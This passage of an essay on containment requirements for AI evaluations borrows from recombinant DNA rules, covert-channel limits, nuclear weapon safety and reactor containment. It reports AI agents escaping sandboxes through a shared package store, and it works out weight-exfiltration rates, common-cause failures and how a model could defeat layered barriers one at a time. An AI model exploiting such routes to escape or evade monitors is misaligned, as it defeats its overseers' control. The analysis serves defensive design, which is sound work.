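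Some of the physical requirements were already measurable. The filters in the cabinets had to remove 99.97% of particles. One type of cabinet passed its leak test if no soap bubble formed at a set pressure. Another had a maximum leak rate in cubic centimetres per second, the same kind of measure engineers use for reactor containment buildings.

There were also three levels of biological containment, named EK1 to EK3 after *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain. EK1 meant K-12 itself, carrying DNA that could not promote its own transfer to other bacteria. EK2 meant a strain or carrier that researchers had weakened further and tested in the laboratory. EK3 meant an EK2 system whose weakness they had also confirmed in animals, including humans or other primates.

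NIH then gave each kind of experiment a pair of levels. The table shows some of the pairs for "shotgun" experiments, in which researchers insert unsorted fragments of an organism's DNA.

| Source of the inserted DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Bacteria of minimal hazard that naturally exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |
| Plants with no known pathogen or dangerous product | P2 with EK1 |
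| Cold-blooded vertebrates that make no potent toxin | P2 with EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 with EK2 |
| Primates | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |

The guidelines made exceptions, such as one for embryonic tissue, which was less likely to contain stray viruses. The last row also shows that a laboratory could trade one step of physical containment for one step of biological containment.

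These requirements look more exact than they were. NIH conceded that, without firm data, the hazards could only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon." It defined just four levels of physical containment, partly because nobody could estimate the hazards well enough to justify more. AI developers who sort models into risk levels could benefit from the same restraint in how many levels they define.

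NIH prohibited some experiments at any level of containment, such as inserting genes for botulinum toxin or deliberately releasing recombinant organisms. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that P4 together with strong biological containment might well have held such organisms, but the consequences of a failure were too serious. A requirement can therefore include a list of things not to build, however good the barrier.

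### One survivor in a hundred million

EK2 came with a number. According to Singer, tests had to show that a genetic marker on the vector would survive outside special laboratory conditions no more than once in 10^8, or a hundred million. (The vector is the piece of DNA, often a small ring called a plasmid, that carries the foreign gene into the cell.)

A later version of the NIH rules, *Appendix I. Biological Containment* (2002), defines the limit more carefully. If the vector is a plasmid, no more than one host cell in 10^8 may perpetuate the inserted fragment under laboratory conditions designed to represent the natural environment. A cell can perpetuate the fragment by surviving or by passing it to another bacterium before dying. NIH had identified the harm as the spread of foreign DNA, so counting only surviving host cells would have missed these transfers.

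Because the limit is a proportion, the number of survivors it allows depends on how many bacteria escape. Singer describes laboratory accidents as involving a few hundred or a few thousand bacteria. At the EK2 limit, about one in 100,000 spills of 1,000 cells would leave a survivor. But a dense culture holds roughly a billion cells per millilitre, so pouring ten litres down the drain would release about 100,000 survivors. The guidelines therefore also limited work with recombinants known to make harmful products to ten litres, unless it had special permission.

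The criterion was also inexpensive to test, because one millilitre of culture contains ten times the cells needed to expect a single survivor at the limit. For AI developers, a hundred million evaluation runs would be very expensive. The runs also would not be independent trials in the way that separate cells roughly are, because once a model has found a way out, all its copies may be able to use it.

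In some cases NIH could ask for results from feeding the bacteria to animals or human volunteers, to check that survival in the laboratory predicted survival in the gut, a step engineers would call validation. NIH certified only the exact combination of host and vector that researchers had tested. Anyone who changed either had to seek a new certificate, although a minor change needed less data. An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to justify its containment claim again whenever it gave the model a new tool or replaced the model with a stronger one.

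### Curtiss's strain

At Asilomar, the geneticist Roy Curtiss III proposed engineering a variety of *E. coli* that would quickly self-destruct if it escaped, and he volunteered to do the work, according to Time's *Making a Safer Microbe*. The resulting strain, χ1776, took longer than expected to develop.

A workshop summary that NIH attached to the guidelines shows why. One approach was to disable a gene that the bacterium needs to make diaminopimelic acid, a building block of its cell wall. Unless the laboratory supplied the chemical, the cell should burst. But the mutation occasionally reversed itself, so Curtiss's group added a second mutation that deleted a stretch of DNA. They never saw the strain with both mutations regain the ability to make the chemical.

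Some of the bacteria survived anyway. When the researchers fed them to rats, some came out alive, and some also grew in flasks that had no diaminopimelic acid but did contain salt and a little food. The cells were producing colanic acid, a slimy substance that let many of them live without a proper wall. The researchers had built the defect they intended, but it did not kill the cells. After they also deleted the genes for colanic acid, they detected no survivors in either test.

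Other plausible changes also didn't work as hoped. Mutations that made the bacteria depend on a supply of purines, which cells use to build DNA, did not reduce the number that survived the rat gut. Some temperature-sensitive mutations behaved differently after the group moved them into a new strain. Curtiss could easily have declared success after the first mutation if he had not had a numerical target to meet and rats in which to test the bacteria.

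Curtiss's patent, *Modified microorganisms and method of preparing and using same*, turns some of this experience into design rules. It recommends deletions, or two mutations affecting the same function, so that the strain is unlikely to regain the lost function. It also requires that researchers be able to monitor the organism without substantially altering it.

By January 1977, nearly two years after Asilomar, NIH had certified χ1776 for use with two plasmids, along with one system based on a virus. According to Singer, nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system. NIH had set criteria before anyone had shown that they could meet them, and it held up experiments that needed a certified system until it had certified one. This is an important precedent for AI, where developers may object that no existing sandbox could meet a numerical limit.

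### Why the rules became looser

In June 1977, a meeting of experts in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. The workshop summary describes earlier evidence for this. Researchers gave K-12 two plasmids that can make ordinary *E. coli* cause disease, and the altered K-12 colonized calves better but was no more able to make them ill. The researchers warned, however, that K-12 could still pass genes to other bacteria inside the body.

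Curtiss himself came to regard experiments with K-12 as harmless and called for easing the rules. After a slow revision, NIH issued new guidelines in December 1978 that lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some entirely.

Talbot considers the new procedure for changing the rules perhaps the most important part of the revision. Anyone could propose a change, NIH would publish it for comment, and an advisory committee would discuss it in an open meeting. NIH amended the guidelines this way about every three months. By 1983, researchers had made millions of recombinant clones without demonstrating an actual hazard. The University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) now lists most cloning in *E. coli* K-12 as exempt, except when the DNA comes from more dangerous organisms.

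The DNA rules started strict and were relaxed because evidence about the hazard was reassuring, not because researchers were in a hurry. That precedent alone doesn't justify relaxing AI rules over time. The AI evidence of 2026 has so far been worrying, since models in ordinary evaluations broke into real organizations. The procedure does carry over to AI, so a developer should state in advance what evidence would justify a looser limit and what evidence would call for a tighter one.

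### Covert channels in bits per second

Computer security specialists took a similar step when they quantified the covert channels that Lampson had described. In 1983 the US Department of Defense issued its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which set out graded ratings for computers that handle classified information. To earn the higher ratings, a developer had to search for covert channels and determine the maximum bandwidth of each by measurement or engineering estimate.

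The Orange Book's guidance treated a covert channel's bandwidth as high if it exceeded 100 bits per second, because many computer terminals of the day ran at about that speed and a system that leaked information that fast was hard to call secure. It considered channels below one bit per second acceptable in most settings. It also advised developers to provide a way to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

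These figures gave designers a target and evaluators a standard to compare measured channels against, but they were not based on an analysis of harm. The one-bit threshold was chosen largely because many slow channels were built so deeply into existing systems that removing them would have been expensive. The thresholds also applied to each channel separately, so ten channels could each meet the guidance while together leaking almost ten bits per second.

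### One limit, two secrets

The same difficulty arises with a modern limit on outgoing data. Suppose a laboratory allows one gigabyte (GB) a day to leave the network where it evaluates a model, and the model's weights take up one terabyte (TB), or 1,000 GB. If *S* is the size of the material, *k* is the factor by which an attacker can compress it and *R* is the permitted rate, the shortest time in which it can leave is

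*T* = *S* / (*kR*).

At one gigabyte a day, sending out the uncompressed weights takes 1,000 days, or 100 days if an attacker can compress them tenfold. The same limit is about 11,600 bytes per second, so sending out a 100-byte password takes about a hundredth of a second. The table compares this limit with the Orange Book's one bit per second.

| Material | At 1 GB per day | At 1 bit per second |
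|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 TB | 1,000 days | About 250,000 years |
| Weights compressed tenfold, 100 GB | 100 days | About 25,000 years |
| Password, 100 bytes | About 0.01 seconds | About 13 minutes |

A limit of one gigabyte a day may therefore meet a requirement to keep the weights from leaking for three months, but it is useless for protecting a password. At 10 megabytes (MB) a day, leaking the compressed weights would take 27 years, but leaking the password would still take less than a second.

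Even for the weights, the limit only delays a theft, so someone has to notice the leak before it is complete. OpenAI's models first reached the internet 54 days before the alert that exposed the July affair. Over the same period, a leak of one gigabyte a day would have released 54 GB, more than half of the compressed weights in this example. The laboratory would therefore also need a figure for the longest time a leak could go undetected.

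The limit also has to cover the whole boundary. If each of 100 copies of a model has its own allowance of one gigabyte a day, and they divide the compressed file among them, they can send it out in one day instead of 100. This is realistic, given how readily OpenAI's agents pooled their work in July.

### The running example as three requirements

The rule about outside systems can now become a requirement that an inspector could check. The figures below are illustrative, and a real laboratory would have to justify its own.

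| Harm | Requirement | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks into an outside machine | No connection from the evaluation network reaches a machine that is not on an approved list, even if an attacker controls any one internal service | Outside testers control each service in turn for two weeks, and a recorder that they cannot alter registers no such connection |
| The model copies out its weights | All runs together send out no more than 10 MB a day, by all routes combined | For 30 days, testers try to send 1 GB a day, and no more than 10 MB leaves in any 24 hours |
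| The model passes out a secret | No password or key inside the boundary works outside it | Before each evaluation, staff who did not build the environment search it and try every password and key they find on outside systems, and all of them fail |

The first requirement builds on OpenAI's rule that one compromised service must not give access to the internet, and it also specifies how much effort testers must make. The approved list should be very short, because a machine on it can be used to reach other machines.

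In the second requirement, "all routes" includes the drives that people carry. A terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the laboratory would have to either log every drive that leaves the room or forbid drives. Ten megabytes is still ample for an evaluation because it holds well over a million words of results.

The third requirement deals with the password by removing it, since no practical limit on bandwidth would stop it from leaking. It doesn't cover secrets the model learned in training, so those would need their own requirement, perhaps that the developer replace any password found in the training data.

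A stricter criterion is not always better, because it costs more to meet. In a discussion of *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, an engineer who had worked on large cloud systems said that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement is far more expensive than the one before. The team also loses features and speed, because it can't add anything too complicated to prove correct. This is an argument for leaving features such as a package store out of a contained evaluation, since the team then doesn't have to prove that they are safe.

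### Can anyone specify an AI system?

Byrnes wrote the essay to answer Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who thinks AI safety should borrow far more from established engineering. Achiam wrote in 2021 that the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices was among the dumbest mistakes a group of very smart people had ever made. A year later he called for a written specification, even if producing it was "like pulling teeth." He pictured hundreds of pages defining specific behaviours and error tolerances for each area of use.

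Byrnes's reply draws on about six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a probe that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. He says high-reliability engineers know exactly what a device must do and in what conditions, and understand it well enough to predict its performance from its parts. Their tests produce detailed measurements to compare with those predictions, because a pass alone could hide something they had not thought of.

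This approach suits a sensor, which must report a quantity every so many milliseconds with no more than a given amount of noise. But Byrnes asks what the specification would be for an artificial general intelligence that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have written down how to run a modern cloud-computing business, because the idea did not exist. Such an AI would be valuable because it could do things its makers had not imagined.

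Byrnes argues that specifying only what the AI must not do fails to solve the problem, because no one knows how to build an AI that reliably obeys either the letter or the spirit of the prohibitions. If it obeys the letter, a clever AI will find loopholes, however long the list. If it obeys the spirit, 300 pages of prohibitions would add nothing to a single line telling it not to do bad things.

This argument is persuasive about the model's conduct, but it has much less force against a barrier, which does not depend on the model's compliance. If there is no network cable, it makes no difference how the model interprets the rule against using the internet. The recombinant DNA guidelines worked in much the same way. NIH could not specify what a random fragment of monkey DNA would do inside a bacterium, so it specified how often the fragment could persist outside the laboratory, which researchers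 could measure without knowing what the fragment did.

A commenter on the essay made a related point using the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies industrial accidents. Designers can specify the outcomes they want to avoid and the system states in which events beyond their control could cause them. If lightning must not strike a device, the designers should treat "outdoors during a thunderstorm" as a state to prevent. For an evaluation, one such state is a sandbox that has both a working password and a route to the internet. An inspector can check for that state without predicting what the model would do in it.

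Car engineers face the same problem with automatic brakes. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian, so nobody can fully specify the software that recognizes one. But engineers can require the whole car to keep a minimum distance from anything in front of it, and work out from that what the recognition software has to achieve.

Barriers also have loopholes, such as OpenAI's package store and Lampson's covert channels, but these are physical or logical routes that engineers can search for and remove. Loopholes in a rule like "don't break the law" come from what the words mean, so engineers can't close them by changing hardware or software.

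In another exchange under the essay, a commenter suggested that engineers aim for high reliability on narrow tasks, such as a 99.99% success rate against certain kinds of hacks. Byrnes replied that reliability under familiar conditions is not robustness under new ones. A car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track may fail in cold rain. For a sandbox, the new conditions are later models. A filter that has stopped every existing attacker may have a flaw that only a stronger one can find, so the laboratory would have to repeat the test for each new model. The protection from a missing cable depends much less on the attacker's skill, which is a good reason to prefer it where the work allows.

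Byrnes thinks autonomous AI will have to work the first time. He calls the engineering practices on his list the bare minimum for such a system, but says he doesn't know how to apply them here. He suspects the specification would have to describe the AI's motivation more than its actions. He and Achiam therefore disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Achiam thinks people could write the specification if they sat down to do it, while Byrnes thinks nobody yet understands the subject well enough.

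Achiam has a point about current models. Another commenter noted that AI companies already write long and growing specifications of how a chatbot should respond to a medical question or a request for a bioweapon. The dispute hardly matters for containment during an evaluation, because those requirements concern cables, services and passwords. But an AI that runs a company has to send emails, sign contracts and hire people, all of which affect systems outside any boundary. A limit of 10 MB a day would allow more than enough text for all of this, including fraudulent contracts.

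## Designing barriers that fail independently

An evaluation can have a boundary even if an AI that runs a company cannot, so its designers can build barriers that meet the requirement. Suppose each run must have less than a one-in-a-million chance of changing any machine outside an approved list. A single barrier is unlikely to be enough. A sandbox that fails once in 100 serious attempts would have to become 10,000 times more reliable. Building several barriers of ordinary quality is usually easier, so designers divide the permitted probability among layers that would all have to fail together for a breach to occur.

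### The arithmetic of layers

Take a sandbox, a virtual machine and a network barrier that each fail once in 100 demands, a demand being an occasion when the barrier has to hold. If a model must get through all three, multiplying gives

1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

The designers could reach the same target with two layers that each fail once in 1,000 demands. Either way, the multiplication assumes that the failure of one layer doesn't make the failure of the next any more likely. In full, the chance that layers *A*, *B* and *C* all fail is

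*P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*) × *P*(*C* given *A* and *B*),

and designers may replace the last two terms with plain failure rates only if the layers fail independently.

A common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw defeats several barriers at once, breaks the assumption that barriers fail independently. Suppose each of three layers fails once in 100 demands. If the failures were independent, all three layers would fail together once in a million demands. But if 5% of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all three, such as a stolen password that gives control of the whole system, they fail together about 5 times in 10,000 demands, or about 500 times as often. A laboratory that performs 100,000 runs a year, with one demand on the barriers per run, should then expect about 50 escapes a year instead of one every ten years.

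Reliability engineers often write the shared fraction as β. For *n* layers that each fail with probability *p*, and a shared cause that always defeats all of them, the chance of total failure is about

β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]^*n*.

Adding layers shrinks only the second term.

| Layers, each failing once in 100 demands | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 5% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
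| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 6 in 10,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 5 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | About 5 in 10,000 |

With β at 5%, no number of layers can make the system more than 20 times as reliable as a single layer. To keep the shared cause's contribution to one in a million, the designers would have to ensure that it causes no more than one in 10,000 of each layer's failures. No laboratory will see enough failures to measure such a small fraction, so the designers have to argue for it from how they built the layers and what connects them.

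### Nuclear weapons after Goldsboro

Nuclear weapon designers learned about shared causes from accidents. In early US weapons, crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb until shortly before use, so a crash could set off the conventional explosive but could not cause a nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the nuclear material inside during manufacture. This protected workers and made the weapons quicker to use, but safety now depended on switches. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* explains how an accident could operate them. Many armed the bomb when a small motor received 28 volts from the aircraft, which a short circuit could also supply. Other devices responded to the acceleration or air pressure of a real release, which a bomb that falls by accident may also experience.

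On January 24, 1961, a B-52 carrying two nuclear weapons broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb came down by parachute. The breakup and fall had damaged or activated three of its four safety mechanisms. The fourth, a simple low-voltage switch, was still set to "safe." Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons lab, later pointed out that shorted wires and human error had left such switches armed on other flights. Because a single event had defeated the other three mechanisms, the bomb's safety depended on that switch alone.

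Later accidents exposed other gaps. In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana and caught fire, so its five weapons went through extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Crashes near Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and Thule, Greenland, in 1968 scattered radioactive material over wide areas.

By then, government agencies were stating the risk in incompatible ways. Some assumed an accident had already happened, while others factored in the small chance of an accident. Weaver adds that it was unclear whether a figure covered one weapon or all of them, and one year or a weapon's lifetime. On March 14, 1968, Carl Walske settled these questions in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for nuclear weapons and also regulated nuclear power. Walske chaired the committee through which the military set requirements for weapon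 designers.

Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, quotes two limits on the probability of a premature nuclear detonation. In normal storage and operation, before the signal that begins arming, the probability that faulty components cause one must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime. In abnormal environments, such as a fire or a crash, the limit is one in a million per exposure or accident. In Wolfgang's summary of the criteria, a detonation counts if its nuclear yield exceeds the equivalent of four pounds of TNT.

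The limit for accidents applies once an accident has happened, so designers could not meet it by arguing that bombers rarely crash. An AI developer could likewise calculate the chance of an escape assuming that the model is trying to escape. The developer could not then use a hopeful estimate of the model's alignment to make up for a weak barrier.

### Strong links and weak links

Sandia had a numerical target but didn't know whether existing weapons met it. There had been too few accidents for useful statistics, so its safety engineers began testing how components behaved in accident conditions. They displayed the results in what they called a "burned board room." Circuit boards could melt and form new connections, wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and an impact could force a switch closed. If engineers can't predict what a component does in a fire, they can't give it a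 failure probability, let alone show that it fails independently of nearby components.

Within two years the engineers had a new approach, Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. It rests on three principles:

- **Isolation** keeps stray energy away from the parts needed for a detonation. Designers enclose these parts in a barrier that blocks electrical energy.
- **Incompatibility** ensures that nothing except a deliberate command resembles the arming signal. The barrier has an opening for that signal, guarded by a mechanical switch called a strong link, which responds only to a complex pattern that is extremely unlikely to occur in an accident. The weapon doesn't store the pattern, and a wrong pattern permanently locks the switch.
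- **Inoperability** ensures that the weapon stops working before its protection does. Designers make some part that is essential for a detonation from a material that fails at a fairly low temperature. They call this part a weak link.

Wolfgang calculates the probabilities for a simplified warhead. An ordinary safety switch and two strong links each have at most a one-in-1,000 chance of being enabled prematurely. Multiplying these probabilities gives at most one in a billion, the limit required for normal conditions. For accidents, the designers assume that the ordinary switch has already failed, so the two strong links give at most one in a million.

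A fierce fire eventually defeats both strong links, so it is a common cause of failure. Sandia arranged for the heat to disable the weapon before opening the strong links. If a strong link holds up to about 600°C and a weak link fails at about 150°C, a fire that heats both evenly will destroy the weak link long before it threatens the strong link. Wolfgang compares this "thermal race" to one between a steel combination lock and an ice cream bar. Designers still have to show that the weak link heats up in time when the flames reach the strong link first.

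This approach made the analysis manageable because the safety claim rested on a few simple parts. Engineers had to show that the barrier stays intact, that the strong links ignore every signal but the right one, and that the weak link fails first, instead of predicting what every wire would do in every crash. Anderson's panel wanted a small reference monitor for the same reason. Dividing up the probability also helped because, according to Wolfgang, testing one part to a one-in-a-million standard would use up tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the weapons would ever need.

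The one-in-a-million figure is a calculation, and Weaver and Wolfgang, both Sandia engineers, are describing their own laboratory's method. Weaver acknowledges that the multiplication works only if the subsystems are independent, which is harder to achieve in more complex designs. No US weapon has ever detonated by accident, but this is weak evidence for the method because the weapons that lacked strong links and weak links have the same record.

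The new design also spread slowly. Military planners needed weapons that would always work when ordered, and every extra safety switch could stop one from working. In 1990, more than twenty years after engineers first recommended the design, only half of the stockpile had it. For some weapons, the data needed for a credible safety analysis did not exist, according to the summary of an expert panel's review, *Nuclear weapon safety*. AI developers face a similar trade-off, and a numerical requirement won't by itself make them retrofit a system that seems to work.

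### How reactor containment lost its independence

Reactor designers at first relied on distance. An early rule of thumb set the distance in miles between a reactor and the nearest homes at 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts, or about 17 miles for a large plant producing three million kilowatts. To build closer to cities, power companies enclosed their reactors in strong, nearly airtight containment buildings.

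Containment became one part of a strategy called defence in depth, along with accident prevention, backup safety systems and emergency planning. But the strategy did not specify how strong the building should be or how much it could leak (Hessheimer and Dameron, 2006, *Containment Integrity Research at Sandia National Laboratories*). The AEC addressed this in 1962 with rules requiring designers to define a worst credible accident and an expected leak rate.

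In the same year, the AEC received an application for a twin-reactor plant at Ravenswood, in the middle of New York City. The AEC's staff calculated that, even if all the other safety systems worked, the containment would have to leak no more than 0.0001 cubic feet of air per minute, or about half a teaspoon. The power company withdrew its application in 1963. If they had only had a principle to apply, such as "containment must protect the public", the AEC and the company might have argued for years.

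These calculations treated the building as a last barrier that would hold even if everything inside failed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, describes in a short history how experts came to doubt this. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, so it can melt if a pipe breaks and the emergency cooling also fails. Engineers were confident that a small reactor's containment would hold the molten fuel, but reactors were growing rapidly, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion.

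In 1966 the AEC set up a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety expert at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its report, delivered in October 1967, considered a meltdown improbable but acknowledged that one could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. Regulators had counted cooling and containment as separate layers, and now the second depended on the first. If cooling fails in one of every 1,000 accidents and the building independently fails in one of every 1,000, both fail in one in a million. If a melted core breaches the building one time in ten, the figure is one in 10,000. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

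The AEC now relied much more on emergency cooling, which it had hardly tested. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tried it on a simulated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure kept the emergency water from reaching the core, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break that had caused the simulated accident. The tests called into question the calculations that predicted success, and they showed how an accident might disable the safety system meant to control it. They did not show that real cooling systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways.

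The AEC's General Design Criteria of 1971 require an "essentially leak-tight" containment. They also require designers to separate the systems that shut a reactor down in an emergency from those that run it day to day, and to use different kinds of equipment where practical. The last two requirements address common-cause failure. Without them, a plant could keep adding backup systems that all rely on the same faulty sensor.

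### Leak tests and models taken to failure

A containment building must meet a measurable limit on leakage. Appendix J to the federal reactor regulations requires operators to pressurize the closed building to about the peak pressure expected in the accident it was designed for, then measure how much air escapes. They also test hatches, seals and valves separately. A typical limit for a large building is around 0.1% of its air per day. For a building of two million cubic feet, that is about 1.4 cubic feet per minute, roughly 14,000 times the limit calculated for Ravenswood.

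Most safety barriers stand idle until an accident, so a fault can go unnoticed for months. Some containments, however, are partly self-testing. Operators of one type keep the air pressure inside slightly below the pressure outside, so any leak during normal operation runs inward. A significant leak also makes the low pressure harder to maintain, which alerts the staff. An AI laboratory could similarly run a harmless program in each sandbox that tries to reach the internet every few minutes, with an alarm if it succeeds.

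Leak tests do not show how much more pressure a building could take. Between 1983 and 2001, Sandia pressurized increasingly large containment models until they failed. The steel models withstood four to six times their design pressure, and the reinforced-concrete models 2.5 to 3.5 times. A quarter-scale model in prestressed concrete, which contains tensioned steel cables, ruptured at about 1.4 megapascals, 3.6 times its design pressure.

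For Sandia's tests, Parks defines functional failure as the point at which a containment no longer prevents significant leakage. Steel models without a backup structure tended to burst, whereas concrete models tended to leak while still standing, because their thin steel lining tore. Lambert reports in *Posttest destructive examination of the steel liner* that a large tear ended the test of a one-sixth-scale concrete model. A barrier can therefore fail without dramatic damage, as a sandbox does when it leaks data while appearing to run normally.

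Before that test, ten organizations independently predicted how the model would behave, according to *Round-robin analysis of the behavior of a 1:6-scale reinforced concrete containment model*. Reviewing the whole programme, Hessheimer and Dameron conclude that engineers can predict how a containment will stretch overall, but that predicting where it will tear is "at best an uncertain proposition." Strain built up at irregular features, such as around an equipment hatch. Real buildings have more of these features than the models did, so Hessheimer and Dameron treat the model results as an upper limit on what a real building could withstand.

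Even a large margin protects only against the threat that engineers tested. Sandia National Laboratories raised the pressure slowly in models at ordinary temperatures. A building that can take four times its design pressure may still fail if molten fuel goes through its floor. Sandia had a rule against knowingly ruling out any potential way of failing in its models, but no single model could include every kind of accident.

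On March 28, 1979, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Hydrogen escaped into the containment building and burned, and one sensor recorded a spike of 28 pounds per square inch above normal air pressure, but the building held. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out nearly all its emergency generators and much of its power distribution equipment. Three reactors lost cooling and their fuel melted, and heat and pressure then made their containments leak. The plant had several generators and several ways to cool each reactor, but the same flood reached much of the equipment they depended on.

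### What the layers of an AI system share

OpenAI also calls its approach defence in depth. If one layer fails, OpenAI expects others to prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alert. Whether they do depends on what the layers share, which a list of safeguards doesn't show. In the July incident, as OpenAI described it, the failure of one shared service, the package store, defeated the bans on both internet access and communication between agents.

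After that incident, OpenAI removed some shared services and cut back standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. Both changes reduce β. Strengthening each sandbox would reduce *p*, which is also useful but protects less against a cause that bypasses every sandbox.

The September 20 incident partly tested these layers. The network barrier failed because it was misconfigured. The monitor flagged the contact within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) reports that the system did not stop the run automatically, as OpenAI had intended. Someone cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later.

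The barrier and the automatic stop therefore failed in the same incident. If each failed independently once in 100 demands, both would fail together once in 10,000. One incident is weak evidence, and the two faults may have been unrelated, but it gives some reason to doubt either that the failures are independent or that each is as rare as one in 100. OpenAI then added blocks in what it describes as two independent layers. According to Diario TI, outside evaluators cautioned that they had not verified all of the company's fixes.

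An AI developer's layers can share software, credentials, administrators and monitoring models.

Shared software is easy to miss because products from different suppliers can contain the same component. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression library, that affected Node.js and Bun, which run JavaScript programs, and Envoy, which directs network traffic. A laboratory that ran its tools on Node.js and filtered its traffic with Envoy might count these as two separate barriers even though both contained the same flaw.

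A single credential can defeat several barriers even if none of them has a software flaw. In many cloud systems, a senior administrator's account can change virtual machines, network rules and logs. Anyone who obtains the account's password can change all three without having to break through each layer separately.

Administrators are a shared cause of failure when one team manages every barrier. If the team misunderstands how a service handles outside requests, it will probably configure both the inner and outer barriers on the same wrong assumption, and its own review is unlikely to catch the mistake.

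The shared monitoring model is the hardest of the four to judge. As Business Today describes it, OpenAI's monitoring begins with probes that look for patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full record. The differences between these methods are useful, since a model that keeps its intentions out of its written reasoning might still trigger a probe. But all of them are built on AI models, and models trained on similar data may miss similar things. OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. The company argues that this will let its safeguards improve as fast as its models do, but closely related models could end up building, testing and monitoring the same barrier.

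| Shared element | What it can defeat together | What a design for separate failure would change |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Sandbox, virtual machine and traffic filter | Build the inner and outer barriers from different code, and check which libraries each contains |
| Credentials | Virtual machines, network rules and logs | Control the outer barrier from separate accounts, and keep their keys out of the research network |
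| Administrators | The settings of every layer | Give the outer barrier to another team, and never change two layers at the same time |
| Monitoring model | Alerts, investigations and automatic stops | Add a simple trigger that uses no AI, such as a device that cuts the connection if it sees forbidden traffic |

The last row of the table reflects the approach in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand an AI component well enough to show that it will almost never fail. They would trust it as little as possible and surround it with guards. Some of those guards may use AI themselves, but simpler ones should watch them, ending with guards that engineers have built and checked by conventional methods. They concede that this is difficult for a self-driving car, whose guard has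 to recognize other vehicles. It is easier for containment, because a device can detect traffic on a cable without understanding what the traffic means.

### Applying the weapon principles to an evaluation

A laboratory could also adapt Sandia's principles to the evaluation that must not affect outside systems. For isolation, it would leave out the internet connection. For incompatibility, it would make sure nothing the model can produce resembles permission to send data out. Results would leave only after a person entered a code stored outside the boundary, as the arming pattern is kept out of the weapon.

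For inoperability, the laboratory needs something that stops the model before the barrier gives way. OpenAI's Control Room partly does this, since it refuses all requests for model output if it breaks down. The Insider reports that it also does so if an attacker interferes with it, and that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. But Control Room is only partly a weak link, because a network breach can leave it unaffected, whereas a fire necessarily heats the weak link.

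A closer equivalent would let the model run only while the barrier is intact. For example, the laboratory could encrypt the model's weights and keep the key in a separate device that would erase it after detecting unexpected traffic on an outgoing cable. The servers would have to fetch the key at short intervals and delete their copies in between. A false alarm would stop the evaluation, so researchers would probably dislike the device as much as the military disliked extra switches.

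Separation is also expensive and inconvenient. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose views InfoCom reports, says that training needs many different resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, whether in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that the safety benefits would justify this burden for a company that did it alone. His objection has some force against physically separating all research, but much less against isolating a few dangerous evaluations, which need fewer people and tools.

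### When the contained system looks for the shared cause

A serious objection to the calculation is that a capable model, unlike a fire, might search for the part that every safety device depends on. Even if only 5% of random failures have a shared cause, an attacker that looks for that cause can use it in nearly all of its successful attacks. In July, many agents reached the same shared service simply by trying to solve their tasks.

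Even layers that share nothing provide much less protection if an attacker can get past them one at a time. Suppose a model has a one-in-100 chance of passing each of three independent layers on any attempt. If it had to pass all three in one attempt, it would need a million attempts on average. But if it keeps its position after passing a layer, it needs only about 300, because the 100 attempts for each layer are added rather than multiplied.

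An alarm between the layers can restore the multiplication. Suppose that each failed attempt has a probability *d* of triggering an alarm that ends the run and erases the model's progress. The model's chance of passing one layer before the alarm stops it is

*p* / [*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)],

and the table gives the result for three layers when *p* is one in 100.

| Chance that a failed attempt ends the run | Chance that a run gets through all three layers |
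|---|---|
| 0% | Certain, given enough time |
| 10% | About 8 in 10,000 |
| 50% | About 8 in 1,000,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

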